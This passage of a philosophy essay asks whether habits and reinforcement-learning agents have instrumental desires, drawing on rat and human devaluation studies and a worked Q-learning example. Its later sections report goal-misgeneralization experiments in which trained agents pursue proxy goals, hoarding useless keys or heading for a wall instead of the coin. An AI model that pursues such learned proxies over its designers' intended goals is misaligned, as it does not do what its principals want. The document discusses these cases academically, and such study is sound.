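Before choosing among these explanations, we need to know that the rat has stopped wanting the food. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* (1995), Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press for pellets and then tested them when they were less hungry. Being less hungry had no detectable effect on their pressing unless they had already eaten the pellets in that state. A rat apparently has to eat pellets when it is less hungry to learn that they are less attractive then.

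Until the rat finds out, it may go on valuing the pellets as highly as before. Its pressing would then still be based on a desire for pellets, though an outdated one, and a correct belief about how to get them. Similarly, someone might order a large dessert before a meal and discover only when it arrives that she is too full to enjoy it. She wanted the dessert when she ordered it, so she wasn't acting on an instrumental desire that had lost its basis.

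This possibility extends to some pressing that looks like a habit. In another of the experiments, even extensively trained rats pressed less when they had had more chances to eat the pellets while less hungry. So a rat can seem insensitive to a change in the food's value partly because it has had too little experience of the new value. Making a rat sick changes its attitude to the pellets more drastically, but a hungry rat that dislikes one kind of pellet still wants food. If it presses in the hope of getting something else to eat, its desire to press is again based on a desire for food.

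### Trying to produce habits in people

People can at least report whether they still want the food. Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009), in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, recruited 32 people who liked chocolate and corn chips and asked them to fast for at least six hours. In a brain scanner, they saw abstract images, each indicating a button that could earn either M&Ms or Fritos. They could press as often as they liked. A reward became available at unpredictable moments, about once every ten seconds, and the next press collected it. Animals form habits faster on this kind of schedule than when rewards depend on the number of presses.

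Half the participants trained for two eight-minute sessions on one day. The others did four sessions a day for three days, which gave them six times as much practice. Each participant then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant, and went back into the scanner for three minutes in which presses earned nothing. The one-day group pressed less for the snack they had eaten. The three-day group kept pressing for it, although their pleasantness ratings for it had fallen about as much as the other group's.

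The participants' ratings make it less likely that they still wanted the snack. An intrinsic desire to press buttons is not very plausible either. Tricomi and colleagues kept the test short because participants eventually realise that no rewards are coming, and someone who enjoyed pressing for its own sake would have no reason to care. The pressing could still be a bare response or the result of a stray desire.

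The scans fit a bare response slightly better. Over the three days, part of the posterior putamen, which corresponds roughly to the outer striatum in rats, responded more strongly when the images appeared. We would expect this if the images were beginning to trigger the presses. But the three-minute test was too short for usable scans, so these data come from training, when the participants still wanted both snacks.

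De Wit and colleagues tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to produce habits in people through extra practice. Two of the attempts, in New York and Amsterdam, closely followed the procedure of Tricomi and colleagues.

| Task | People | Practice compared | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing pedals to avoid shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Experimenters disconnected one electrode |
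| Pressing pedals to avoid loud noises | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Experimenters removed one earpiece |
| Pressing keys for imaginary coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal | A "stock market crash" made some coins worthless |
| Pressing buttons for M&Ms or Fritos | 64 | 1 or 3 days | Participants ate one snack until they wanted no more |
| Pressing buttons for M&Ms or popcorn | 51 | 1 or 3 days | Participants ate one snack until they wanted no more |

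None of the five experiments provided evidence that longer practice made people persist more. In the shock experiment, responses to the signal for the disconnected electrode fell by 74% on average, while responses to the signal for the electrode that still worked fell by 2%. In the noise experiment, the difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance, but people with 96 trials per signal adjusted as well as people with only 4. Four laboratories later ran a preregistered experiment together and also found no statistical evidence that the amount of training had an overall effect on habits.

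People kept responding for things they no longer wanted, especially in the two snack experiments. In New York, the one-day group cut their pressing for the unwanted snack by 0.24 presses a second and the three-day group by 0.40. A rough calculation from their totals suggests they had averaged about 3.3 and 2.5 presses a second in training, respectively, so both groups kept up most of their pressing. But sixteen minutes of practice is unlikely to create a strong habit, and people with three days of practice were no more persistent.

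Perhaps they pressed because they thought they were supposed to. In Amsterdam, participants then took another test, with instructions to respond only for the snack they preferred. Each image appeared 27 times, for 0.8 seconds each time, because time pressure should make habits harder to resist. They pressed about 22 times for the snack they preferred and fewer than 3 times for the other. If the images had simply been triggering presses, it would be surprising that an instruction could suppress them so easily. The earlier pressing might therefore have come from a desire to do the task properly and a belief that doing so meant pressing.

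Instructions may also help explain why the 2009 results differed. According to de Wit and colleagues, Tricomi's participants were told only on the first day that they didn't have to go on pressing for food they didn't want. The one-day group took the test that same day, but the three-day group took it two days later and may simply have forgotten that they were free to stop. De Wit and colleagues suspect that such details are minor, and mention other possible explanations, including the stress of being in a noisy scanner. They also cite a diary study in which new habits took 66 days to form on average, so three days may not be enough.

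*Kicking the habit (2018)* raises a related doubt about tests that de Wit and others used in 2007 and 2013. Participants seemed to respond habitually, but other tests showed that they knew enough about the outcomes to have based their responses on that knowledge. Such a person may have everything that an instrumental desire is based on, even though the original test suggests a habit.

### Behaviour that stays in its usual place

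The best evidence for bare responses in people comes from outside these button-pressing tasks. De Wit and colleagues describe a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more stale popcorn there, but habit strength did not predict how much they ate in a meeting room. A desire to eat popcorn, whether stray or intrinsic, should normally still be present in the meeting room, whereas a response that the cinema triggers should not occur there.

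This evidence isn't conclusive, because places can also bring desires to mind. Someone may want to phone her sister whenever she passes her old school, but not think of it anywhere else. Still, explaining the popcorn eaters' behavior this way requires assuming that they wanted popcorn only in cinemas. A learned link between the cinema and eating is a simpler explanation.

Recent work on attention describes habits that have even less to do with wanting. *The Attention Habit II* (2025) reviews evidence that people keep noticing things once associated with reward, even when noticing them no longer helps. These biases can be slow to change and can operate without awareness. A person's eyes can jump to a red circle because red circles used to earn money, without the person wanting to look at it.

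But such biases could also help to produce stray desires. On Sinhababu's theory, desires affect people partly by directing their attention to things they associate with what they want. If the attention persists after the desire has gone, an old means will keep coming to mind, and the person may start planning to use it before remembering that it no longer has a point.

De Wit and colleagues offer a different explanation of why some people persist more than others. In two studies, people who relied more on planning in a separate decision task were better at adjusting when an outcome lost its value. Their tendency to simply repeat rewarded choices was unrelated to how well they adjusted. So people may often persist because they make little use of what they know and want, rather than because they have a strong habit. This resembles the CoffeeWorld case, where the man doesn't connect his friend's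 remark with his plans. The studies don't show whether people who fail to make the connection are acting on a stored desire or only responding to a cue.

### Habits of adopting a goal

A habit can also determine a person's goal without determining how they pursue it. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, give the example of an experienced journalist. Getting interviews has been worthwhile on many previous days, so she adopts that goal today without working out whether it is the best one. But she still has to plan how to get them, because reaching a president takes different steps from reaching a political dissident.

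Cushman and Morris, in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (2015), tested whether people choose goals in this way. In one version of their task, participants chose between two of four actions, numbered 1 to 4 here. Actions 1 and 3 usually led to a blue state, and actions 2 and 4 usually led to a red one. Each action had the same low probability of leading to a green state instead. Participants might then get a reward.

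Suppose a participant chooses action 1, presumably to reach blue, but lands on green by chance and gets a reward. Someone who chose purely by planning would not become keener on blue, because the reward came from green and every action is equally likely to lead to green. Someone with a habit of making a particular movement would become more likely to repeat action 1. But participants became more likely to choose action 3, which, like action 1, usually leads to blue. The reward had apparently strengthened the goal of reaching blue, and participants then chose whichever available action served that goal.

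A simple response to a cue can't easily explain this, since the participants switched to a different action. Whatever the reward strengthened also guided their choice of means, as a desire would. It also seems to have had its own strength. If participants had wanted blue only as much as their desire for the reward and their beliefs about blue warranted, a lucky result at green would have made no difference. Separate-state theorists can explain the effect of that result as a change in a stored desire for blue.

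Reductive theorists could reply that the participants had mistakenly come to believe that aiming for blue paid off. Similarly, a woman who finds a banknote on her way to the library may half-believe that going there is lucky, even if she would laugh at the idea if asked. If the participants had such a belief, their desire to reach blue would have had a complete base in an intrinsic desire and a means-end belief. This reply would be less convincing if asking participants how likely blue was to pay revealed no such belief.

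In any case, they did not have stray desires, because they still wanted the reward and still had reason to think that blue could lead to it. The journalist example would involve a stray desire if we changed it. Suppose her editor tells her that tomorrow's paper will contain only photographs. The next morning she still starts looking for the phone number of a dissident she has never contacted, and stops when she remembers what the editor said. She would have been using an unfamiliar means to pursue a goal that no longer served any purpose.

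Another experiment suggests that people's preferences for means can lag behind what they learn. Kool and colleagues describe a study by Gershman, Markman and Otto in which participants first learned that one action led to a second stage we can call the left room, and another action to the right room. They next learned that the left-hand action was better. Then, while choosing only within the rooms, they found that the right room was more rewarding. When they returned to the original choice, they had shifted towards the right-hand action.

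This shift was smaller when participants had to do a demanding extra task while learning about the rooms, and a short rest before the final choice made it larger again. But a demanding task during the final choice had no effect, though it should have interfered if participants were working out the consequences as they chose. They seem instead to have stored a preference between the first actions and revised it before the final choice, when they had the mental resources to do so.

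This is the kind of storage that separate-state theorists describe, and it shows how a preference for a means might fail to keep up with new information. But participants who kept preferring the left-hand action still had a good reason to. The experimenters had told them that in the final phase only their first choice would earn money, so what they had learned about the rooms no longer mattered.

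### What a better test would look like

We can always reconcile a single observation with more than one account of what an animal believes and wants. Heyes and Dickinson accepted this in a later reply to critics, citing W. V. Quine. We can't test the attribution of a single belief in isolation, any more than a single scientific hypothesis, because we can always save it by changing some other assumption. If a rat presses a lever for food it has learned to dislike, we can say that it still wants the food a little, expects a different food, or is pressing out of habit. Heyes and Dickinson defended their criteria as useful in practice, not as a logical proof that an animal has beliefs and desires.

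Several observations together could still make some explanations much less plausible. Suppose a woman spends weeks pressing a button to earn crisps, then eats so many that she refuses a free bag. An experimenter then puts an unfamiliar cover over the button. If the woman works out how to open the cover and presses the button, she is not just responding to a familiar cue, and her refusal of the free bag suggests that she doesn't want the crisps. If she loses interest when someone asks what the button is for, she probably doesn't enjoy pressing it for its own sake.

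The experimenter would have to ask this only after the woman had opened the cover, since the question might remove the desire. A second group could hear the question beforehand, and if far fewer of them opened the cover, that would be evidence that the thought of the crisps had made the difference. The participants would also need to know that nobody expected them to press, or they might, as in Amsterdam, press because they wanted to do the task properly. A reductive theorist could still say that the woman was carrying out an old intention to earn crisps. To answer that, the experimenter could have someone take the button away before she could press it and see whether she was briefly disappointed.

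## A planner, a value table and a bare policy compared

We can stipulate what a simple artificial agent's mind contains, whereas with rats and people we have to guess it from behaviour. We can then ask what each view of instrumental desire implies about the agent.

Suppose an agent begins each trial by choosing between a key and a coin. The coin is worth 0.5, and taking it ends the trial. The key is worth nothing in itself, but it opens a door with food worth 1 behind it. Eating the food also ends the trial. We can stipulate that the food is the end and the key and the open door are only means to it.

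Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. Eating the food is worth 1, so opening the door, one step before, is worth 0.9, and taking the key, two steps before, is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Since 0.81 is more than 0.5, the agent does best to take the key.

### What each agent stores

The planner stores the values of the food and the coin, and a model of what each action leads to. In the model, having the key allows the planner to open the door, and opening the door gives access to the food. Before acting, the planner follows each path through the model, discounts the rewards along it and takes the first step of the best path. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes a real algorithm of this kind, R-Max. It keeps one table of the situations that actions lead to and another of the reward to expect in each situation, and it looks ahead a fixed number of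 steps. In our example, if a planner looked only two steps ahead, its search along the path to the food would end at opening the door, before any reward, so it would take the coin.

The value table stores a number for each action in each situation: 0.81 for taking the key, 0.5 for taking the coin, 0.9 for opening the door and 1 for eating the food. The agent takes whichever available action has the highest number. It has no record of what any action leads to.

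The bare policy stores only which action to take in each situation. The agent takes the key if it doesn't have it, opens the door once it has the key, and eats once the door is open. We can stipulate that the policy is just a list of these three entries and involves no hidden planning.

As long as nothing changes, all three agents take the key, open the door and eat the food on every trial.

### Making the food worthless

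Suppose the food becomes worthless, like the pellets that experimenters teach rats to dislike. Once someone tells the planner, it changes the stored value of the food to 0. Taking the key is then worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0 = 0, so the planner takes the coin on the next trial.

The bare policy keeps taking the key on every trial, however often it eats the worthless food. Telling it that the food is worthless would make no difference, because it stores nothing about the food's value. Its behaviour will change only if someone retrains it.

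The value table changes gradually. It learns by a method called Q-learning, which adjusts the number for an action each time the agent takes it:

*Q*new = *Q*old + α(*r* + γ*Q*next − *Q*old)

Here *r* is the reward the agent has just received, γ is the discount of 0.9, and *Q*next is the highest number stored for any action in the agent's new situation. If the trial has ended, *Q*next is 0. The part in brackets is the difference between the action's newly estimated value, based on the reward and the new situation, and the value stored in the table. The learning rate α determines how much of this difference the agent corrects. With a learning rate of 0.5, the new number is halfway between *Q*old and *r* + 0.9*Q*next.

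As Butlin explains, this rule passes credit for a reward back through the actions that led to it. If the table starts with zeros and the agent repeatedly takes the route through the door, only the number for eating rises on the first trial. The number for opening the door begins to rise on the second trial, and the number for taking the key on the third.

The food's loss of value spreads back to the earlier steps in the same way. The table below shows the numbers after each trial. The agent updates them in order as it takes the key, opens the door and eats.

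| Trials since the food became worthless | Taking the key | Opening the door | Eating the food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.810 | 0.900 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.810 | 0.900 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.675 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.709 | 0.450 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.557 | 0.281 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 0.405 | 0.169 | 0.031 |

On the first trial, the number for the key stays at 0.81, because the number for opening the door is still 0.9 and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The agent then eats the food and gets nothing, so the number for eating falls halfway from 1 to 0. On the second trial, the number for opening the door falls to 0.675, halfway between 0.9 and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The number for the key first falls on the third trial, to 0.709, halfway between 0.81 and 0.9 × 0.675 = 0.608. By the end of the fifth trial, the agent has taken the key five more times for worthless food, and the number for the key is 0.405. This is less than the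 coin's 0.5, so the agent takes the coin on the sixth trial.

Some of the delay would remain even if the agent had already learned that the food is worthless. Suppose we let it eat the food repeatedly, away from the key and the coin, until its number for eating is 0. When it returns to the original choice, its number for the key is still 0.81. After the next three trials that number is 0.81, 0.608 and 0.405, so the agent takes the key three more times.

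Suppose instead that the food is as good as ever, but someone has changed the lock, so trying the key now ends the trial without food. The number for the key goes through the same values as before, and the agent again takes the key three more times. In the planner, learning that the food is worthless changes a stored value, while learning about the lock changes the model. In the value table, either discovery lowers the number for the key.

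### What the three views imply

| View | Planner | Value table | Bare policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reductive | Wanting the key is wanting food and having the model, suitably related | There is no means-end belief to form part of the desire | There is no means-end belief and no stored value for food |
| Eliminative | It wants food and has a means-end belief, but does not want the key | There is no means-end belief to explain why it takes the key | Only a rule explains why it takes the key |
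| Separate-state | The calculated 0.81 may be a further state | There is a stored number, but it did not come from a belief | There is a stored rule, but it has no strength |

The planner meets all the conditions of the reductive view. The stored value of the food functions as a desire, the model functions as a means-end belief, and the two are suitably related when the planner uses the model to look for a path to the food. If either changes, the motivation to take the key changes too, as Smith says it should. An eliminative theorist can accept all of this and disagree only about whether to call the combination a desire for the key.

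Whether the planner also suits the separate-state view depends on what it does with the result of its calculation. If it recalculates 0.81 on each trial and then discards it, any further state is very brief. But if it saves the result for later trials, it could learn that the food is worthless and still take the key until it next recalculated. It would then have a state that came from its desire and its belief, outlasted part of that basis, and disappeared when it recalculated. That is a stray instrumental desire, much like the one Gregory attributes to the man in the CoffeeWorld case. So the best artificial model of the separate-state view is a planner that saves its results, not a value table.

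*Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* makes a similar distinction. It argues that reinforcement learning systems in general meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency. But it connects a richer kind, which we might reasonably call acting for reasons, with systems that use a model to search forward.

### Why the value table does not fit

Before the food becomes worthless, the numbers in the value table follow the pattern we would expect of instrumental desires. *Utility Engineering (2025)* uses a similar pattern to test whether language models value some things as means. It sets up twenty small scenarios, each with two starting states and two final states. In one scenario, the first starting state has a 70% chance of leading to the good outcome and the second has a 20% chance. If the good outcome is worth 1 and the bad one 0, the starting states should be worth 0.7 and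 0.2. The paper then checks whether a model's preferences over all four states fit some assignment of rewards to the final ones.

Our value table would pass a test like this, because 0.81, 0.9 and 1 are exactly the values implied by a reward of 1 for eating the food. The planner would pass too. Passing therefore shows that an agent values the means in proportion to the end, but not that it worked out the value of the means from the value of the end. The test would be more informative just after the food became worthless. After one trial the table's values are 0.81, 0.9 and 0.5, and no reward given only for eating would produce that pattern. A reward of 0.5, for example, would make the key worth only 0.405.

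A reductive theorist has to find a means-end belief in the value table. The table seems to contain none, unless a system can believe that the key leads to food without storing that anywhere. The theorist might answer that the number 0.81 is itself the belief, because the update rule uses it as a prediction of future reward and corrects it when the prediction is wrong, which is how we expect beliefs to work.

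But this belief would be about reward, and we stipulated that the end is food. Nothing in the number refers to food or a door. The number also combines how good an outcome is with how likely it is. If the door opened only half the time, and a failure ended the trial, the number for the key would average about 0.405, the same as if the door always opened and the food were worth 0.5. A person who discovers that the key no longer fits can lose her belief and still want the food, but the number for the key has no separate part that corresponds to the belief. Finally, the theorist would have to find a desire for reward to go with the belief, but the agent has only a built-in rule to take the action with the highest number.

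The eliminative view does no better, because it explains the action by the desire for the end and the means-end belief, which don't explain it in the value table. If we erased the number for the key, the agent would take the coin, even though its numbers for opening the door and eating were as high as before. Cox's argument that a further state would be redundant therefore fails for this agent, since the number for the key makes it take the key.

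The separate-state view looks more promising, because the value table stores a state for the means that has its own strength and can outlast the value of the end. But the view also holds that a desire and a belief normally produce this state, and the agent learned the number for the key without using a belief that the key leads to the door. It took the key, and the environment then put it in front of the door.

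A separate-state theorist could reply that the agent must register where it has arrived to update its number, and that this may be a fleeting means-end belief, which helps produce the new number before the agent discards it. But an agent can register that one thing followed another without believing that it would do so again. An agent also doesn't need to register where it has arrived to learn such numbers. Butlin describes Monte Carlo control, in which an agent records how much reward follows an action on each occasion and takes the average. Such an agent could arrive at 0.81 for the key without representing which situation the key led to.

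The number for the key also doesn't respond to a mismatch as an instrumental desire should. The man in the CoffeeWorld case would stop wanting to go once he noticed the mismatch. When the value table contains 0 for eating and 0.81 for taking the key, there is already a mismatch, but the 0.81 doesn't change until the agent takes the key again. Designers could have the agent remember which situations followed which actions and rerun its updates between trials. Its numbers would then fall before it acted again, but it would have acquired something very like the planner's model.

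Cox points out that a rational person gains instrumental desires when their base appears, as well as losing them when it goes. The value table does badly here too. Suppose the food becomes good again after the agent has switched to the coin. The planner returns to the key as soon as its information about the food is updated. The value table keeps taking the coin, so its number for the key is never updated. Even if it took the key once by chance, that number would at first fall further, from 0.405 to 0.278, because its number for opening the door is still so low.

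The bare policy prefers the key to the coin only in the sense that it takes the key. It would still take the key if the coin were worth 100, because its rule for that situation doesn't depend on the coin's value. The value table would switch to the coin once it had learned that the coin was worth more than 0.81, so we can at least measure how strong its preference is.

By the neutral definition, neither the value table nor the bare policy seems to have an instrumental desire for the key, because no means-end belief helps explain why it takes the key. We could say that these agents want the key intrinsically, that they have a kind of motive the usual classification leaves out, or that they don't want the key at all.

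### Many intrinsic desires

If we apply Hume's test to the value table and look for a reason to take the key, we find only the number 0.81. The number for eating the food is larger, but nothing in the table marks eating as an end and taking the key as a means. So the agent may seem to want to take the key, open the door and eat, each for its own sake.

The number for the key can also reinforce other actions, as a reward would. Suppose a box is in front of the key, and the agent happens to push it aside. Pushing the box earns nothing, but it lets the agent take the key, an action with the number 0.81, so the number for pushing rises from 0 to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.36. After a second push it is 0.55, and the agent will push the box rather than take the coin. This would happen even if the food had just become worthless, because the number for the key takes two trials to begin falling. On Schroeder's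 learning-based theory, this counts in favour of a desire for the key, since the prospect of taking it seems to be driving the learning.

Training may also fail to distinguish an agent that wants only the food from one that wants the key as well. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a training situation as non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for a substitute goal is also best for the intended one. Such a situation provides no training signal against pursuing the substitute. Our example is non-distinguishing if the substitute goal is to have both the key and the food, since the best way to get both is also the best way to get the food.

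An experiment with a similar task shows what can happen when pursuing one of the two goals no longer serves the other. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in mazes containing keys and chests. It earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of a trial trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

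Langosco and colleagues describe the maze agent as having learned to collect as many keys as possible, which sounds like an intrinsic desire for keys. But the agent with the value table also pursues the key for a while after it becomes useless. The maze agent was trained in mazes where nearly every key was worth having, and the researchers did not train it further in the new mazes, so we can't tell from this test whether its pursuit of keys would have faded with more experience.

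This matters because an intrinsic desire for the key should not fade when the key stops leading to food. Suppose the designers had also rewarded the agent with 0.6 just for taking the key. Once the food became worthless, the number for the key would settle at 0.6, and the agent would go on choosing the key over the coin for ever. Gregory's dancer likewise goes on dancing when it no longer impresses anyone. When taking the key earns nothing in itself, the number falls until the agent switches to the coin, and would keep falling towards 0 if there were no coin. The numbers may look alike at the start, but without a reward for taking the key, its number depends entirely on the reward for eating.

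*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends (2025)* examines what happens when an AI system confuses what a person wants as a means with what the person wants for its own sake. It represents a person's preferences with a reward function and defines the value of a situation by the rewards expected to follow. In our example, taking the key has a reward of 0 and a value of 0.81. If we inferred from the 0.81 that the agent wants the key intrinsically, we would be mistaking a value for a reward.

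Hume's test doesn't favour intrinsic desires here either. A man who can give no further reason for hating pain hates it for itself. But the value table contains no further reasons because the agent doesn't store any, and not wanting something as a means isn't enough for wanting it for its own sake.

The proposal also implies a great many intrinsic desires. A table for a game with a thousand situations and four actions in each would have 4,000 numbers, and most of the supposed desires would be for things like moving left in one particular corner. It is hard to believe that an agent could want all of those for their own sake.

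The bare policy's behaviour doesn't fade regardless of what the designers rewarded, so the lack of fading is no reason to attribute an intrinsic desire. The same three entries could result from rewarding the food, the key or both, so the list alone doesn't favour any of these as what the agent wants.

### A new kind of motive

The agent with the value table takes the key because taking it has led to food, and it will stop if the key fails to lead to food for long enough. It seems natural to call this behaviour instrumental even though no belief is involved. We might therefore recognise a learned motive, a state that guides choice and gets its strength from what an action has led to. The agent need not represent the connection between the action and its result.

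Butlin provides some support for this, arguing that reinforcement learning can produce instrumental behaviour because the learning process is sensitive to how the system's outputs affect its later inputs. He contrasts reinforcement learning systems with AlexNet, a network that learned to label images. Labelling a picture as a panda doesn't affect which picture comes next, so AlexNet can't learn to produce one label for the sake of reaching a better situation. Our value table, however, can learn to take the key because of the situation this leads to. For Butlin, this difference makes reinforcement learning systems agents, while AlexNet merely performs a function.

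A learned motive would explain the value table's behaviour better than an intrinsic desire does. It would explain why the number rises when the key leads to food and falls when it doesn't, why the agent will give up the key for a valuable enough coin, and why the agent takes several trials to respond to a change that the planner can respond to at once.

However, Butlin's theory is about what makes a system an agent with goals, and he says it isn't meant to describe having a goal in mind. On his account, learning gives a whole system the goal of getting more reward, which provides a standard for judging its actions. It follows that taking the key can be instrumental behaviour, but not that the agent desires the key. His account also separates agency from having a desire and a means-end belief. If programmers supplied our planner with its model and it learned nothing, it would have the clearest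 base of the three, but Butlin would not count it as an agent.

Butlin ties agency to a system's history, so the bare policy raises a difficulty. He holds that a system can stop learning and still be an agent, because past learning explains what it does. But he denies this status to a system that learned to imitate the same behaviour by supervised training, which rewards matching the correct output regardless of what that output leads to. Suppose one bare policy comes from practice with the key and the door, and another from copying the first one's choices. They could contain the same three entries, yet on his view only the first would be acting instrumentally.

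Butlin accepts such consequences, even that a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent. Anyone who thinks that what an agent wants depends only on its present state will find this hard to believe. We can avoid the problem while the value table is still learning, because it is true of the table now that its number for the key would fall if the key repeatedly led to nothing. We can't say this about a bare policy that no longer learns, so the case for attributing a learned motive to it depends entirely on its past.

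Another question is whether a learned motive makes sense of an action or only causes it. When Jane exercises for her health, we can see what she finds worthwhile about exercise. The number 0.81 explains why the agent takes the key instead of the coin, but it doesn't represent the key as useful for anything. An experienced chess player may favour a move without being able to say what it will achieve, but she still thinks it will help her win. The value table contains no such general belief. So a learned motive may affect choice as a desire does without giving the agent a reason in the way an instrumental desire does.

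A learned motive also has to guide what the agent does, and stored numbers don't always do this. Many systems have a critic, which estimates the value of situations, and an actor, which chooses actions. The critic's estimates are used to train the actor, but after training the actor can run without them. Langosco and colleagues studied such a system in a game where a coin had always been beside a wall at the end of the level. The critic gave the highest values to situations in which the agent was touching the wall. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent passed through it and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. If the critic's numbers had been the agent's motives, the agent would have acted against its strongest motive every time. More plausibly, the actor behaved like a bare policy after training.

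### No desire for the key

The remaining option is that these agents do not want the key. One argument for this is that, as Butlin notes, some theories hold that part of a desire's function is to motivate action in combination with beliefs. The planner's valuing of food does this. If the planner learns that there is a second key under a mat, it will look there without any practice. The value table's number for taking the key belongs to one action in one situation. It can help the agent learn new ways of reaching the key, as when the agent pushed the box, but it can't combine with new information to produce a new action straight away.

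Denying that the value table has any motive for taking the key still seems too strict. The number it stores for the key makes it choose the key over some alternatives but not others, and helps it learn how to reach the key. Someone who reserves the word "desire" for states that combine with beliefs can avoid it here, but will need another word for what these states do. Their disagreement with someone who speaks of a learned motive may then be mostly about words.

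The case for saying there is no desire is much stronger for the bare policy. It doesn't weigh the key against anything, and if a box were in the way, it would have no entry for that situation. In these respects it resembles a rat that presses a lever only because it is in the usual place.

The main objection is that our verdict might change if a bare policy covered many more situations. Langosco and colleagues propose a test for whether a system is pursuing a goal, based only on its behaviour. The test compares how well the system's movements fit the pursuit of some reward with how well they fit a fixed rule that isn't aimed at anything. In a small grid, the test gave a probability of 0.07 that a policy that had memorised one route and acted at random elsewhere was goal-directed. For a policy that reliably went to where the goal used to be, the probability was more than 0.999.

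Our bare policy is like the memorised route. But designers could add an entry for every position in a large maze, so that the agent reached the key from anywhere and went round any obstacle. It would then behave as if it wanted the key, and an interpretationist might credit it with wanting the key and knowing how to get there. Someone who thinks desires are inner states with a certain role will reply that the designers have only made the list longer. Each entry still specifies a single action, and none depends on what the key is worth or what it leads to. If the food became worthless, the agent would still go to the key from anywhere in the maze until someone retrained it.

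## Whether a system can believe that one thing leads to another without storing it

A bare policy stores no belief that the key leads to food. But people believe some things they have never stored, which philosophers call tacit beliefs. Jane, for example, tacitly believes that the pool is closed to left-handed swimmers. If a policy can tacitly believe that the key leads to food, and also wants food, then a reductive theorist can identify its desire for the key with that belief and desire together.

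Jane's tacit belief is easy to accept because it follows in one obvious step from her stored belief that the pool is closed. The bare policy stores only what to do in three situations, and a rule like "if you have no key, take the key" implies nothing about what the key does. So if the policy believes that the key leads to food, something else must explain why.

### The chess program and its queen

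Daniel Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because opponents could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But according to Dennett, nothing in the program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) quotes the story and works out several ways it could be true.

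The program might check its pieces for moves in order, starting with the least valuable, and get to the queen only if no other piece has a good enough move. If its scoring favours aggressive moves, which are rare in the opening, it will get to the queen too soon. It then acts on the assumption that its other moves are too timid, without representing that assumption. Cummins compares this with a system for finding faults in circuits that checks the capacitors only after verifying the power supply. Once it is checking the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply works, because otherwise it would not have reached that step.

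The information may also lie partly outside the program. Perhaps the program has poor tactics for controlling the centre, and good opponents respond in a way that forces it to bring out its queen to protect its knights. Cummins compares these tactics with directions to his house that mention only turnings and a parked car. Someone who follows them will reach the house, but couldn't work out where it is from the directions alone.

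Or the program may contain the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". This version is the most like our bare policy. Cummins denies that such a program believes it should deploy the queen, because it executes the rule without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled. The program does represent where the pieces are, and it can use those representations as premises in reasoning and, if it learns, correct them in light of evidence. Cummins holds that a belief must be usable as a premise and correctable by evidence, and the instruction is neither.

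Another of Cummins's examples involves a means-end belief more directly. A novice wants to start an appliance, believes that it won't start if it is unplugged, and works out that she should check the plug. A computer system for diagnosing faults may just follow the rule "if it doesn't start, check the plug". Cummins argues that the two do not have the same knowledge in different forms, since the system knows what to do and the novice has to figure it out. We can see the difference if the appliance runs on batteries. The novice can see that her belief about plugs is irrelevant, but the system will still look for a plug.

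Even if the chess program did think it should get its queen out early, it would have a means-end belief only if it also thought that doing so would help it win. A program with an instruction to get its queen out early might do so whatever it was trying to achieve.

### Why some steps cannot be further premises

Cummins's view would be too demanding if it required a system to store everything its reasoning depends on. Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) shows why no reasoner could do that. The Tortoise accepts two premises of a geometrical argument, A and B, but won't accept the conclusion, Z. Achilles asks him to accept a further premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C, but points out that he also needs D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Each premise Achilles adds creates the need for another, so he can never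 write down all of them.

Platonic Realms' *Carroll's Paradox* draws the usual moral that premises are not enough without rules of inference. A reasoner has to move from premises to a conclusion, and another premise can't replace that move.

The same is true of moving from ends to means. If Jane's desire for health and her belief about exercise could move her only with the help of a further belief that she should take the means to her ends, she would need yet another belief to connect that one to the rest. At some point, her attitudes must move her without a further belief. So Smith's "suitable relation" between the desire and the belief can't just be another belief about how they are connected. Similarly, our planner's model stores the fact that the key opens the door, but not the procedure for searching the model.

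Carroll's argument shows that every reasoner must follow some rules without storing them as premises, but it doesn't show that the bare policy believes the key leads to food. The rule Achilles wants the Tortoise to follow applies to any subject matter, whereas the policy's rule applies only to the key. A reasoner can need unstored rules to draw conclusions and still need stored beliefs as premises.

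But the line between the two is not always sharp. Suppose we replaced "the key opens the door" in the planner's model with the rule "if you need the door open, get the key". The planner would follow this rule whether it wanted food, water or shelter behind the door. If it also dropped the rule on discovering that the lock had changed, the rule would do much of what a belief does, although it has the form of an instruction. The bare policy's entry for the key does not serve different goals in this way, and is not dropped when the system discovers that the lock has changed.

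### Belief and desire as the best interpretation

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well (Lederman and Mahowald 2024, *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*), so they don't ask whether a belief is stored. David Chalmers notes that if this view is correct, language models plausibly have beliefs and desires (quoted in Congdon 2025, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*).

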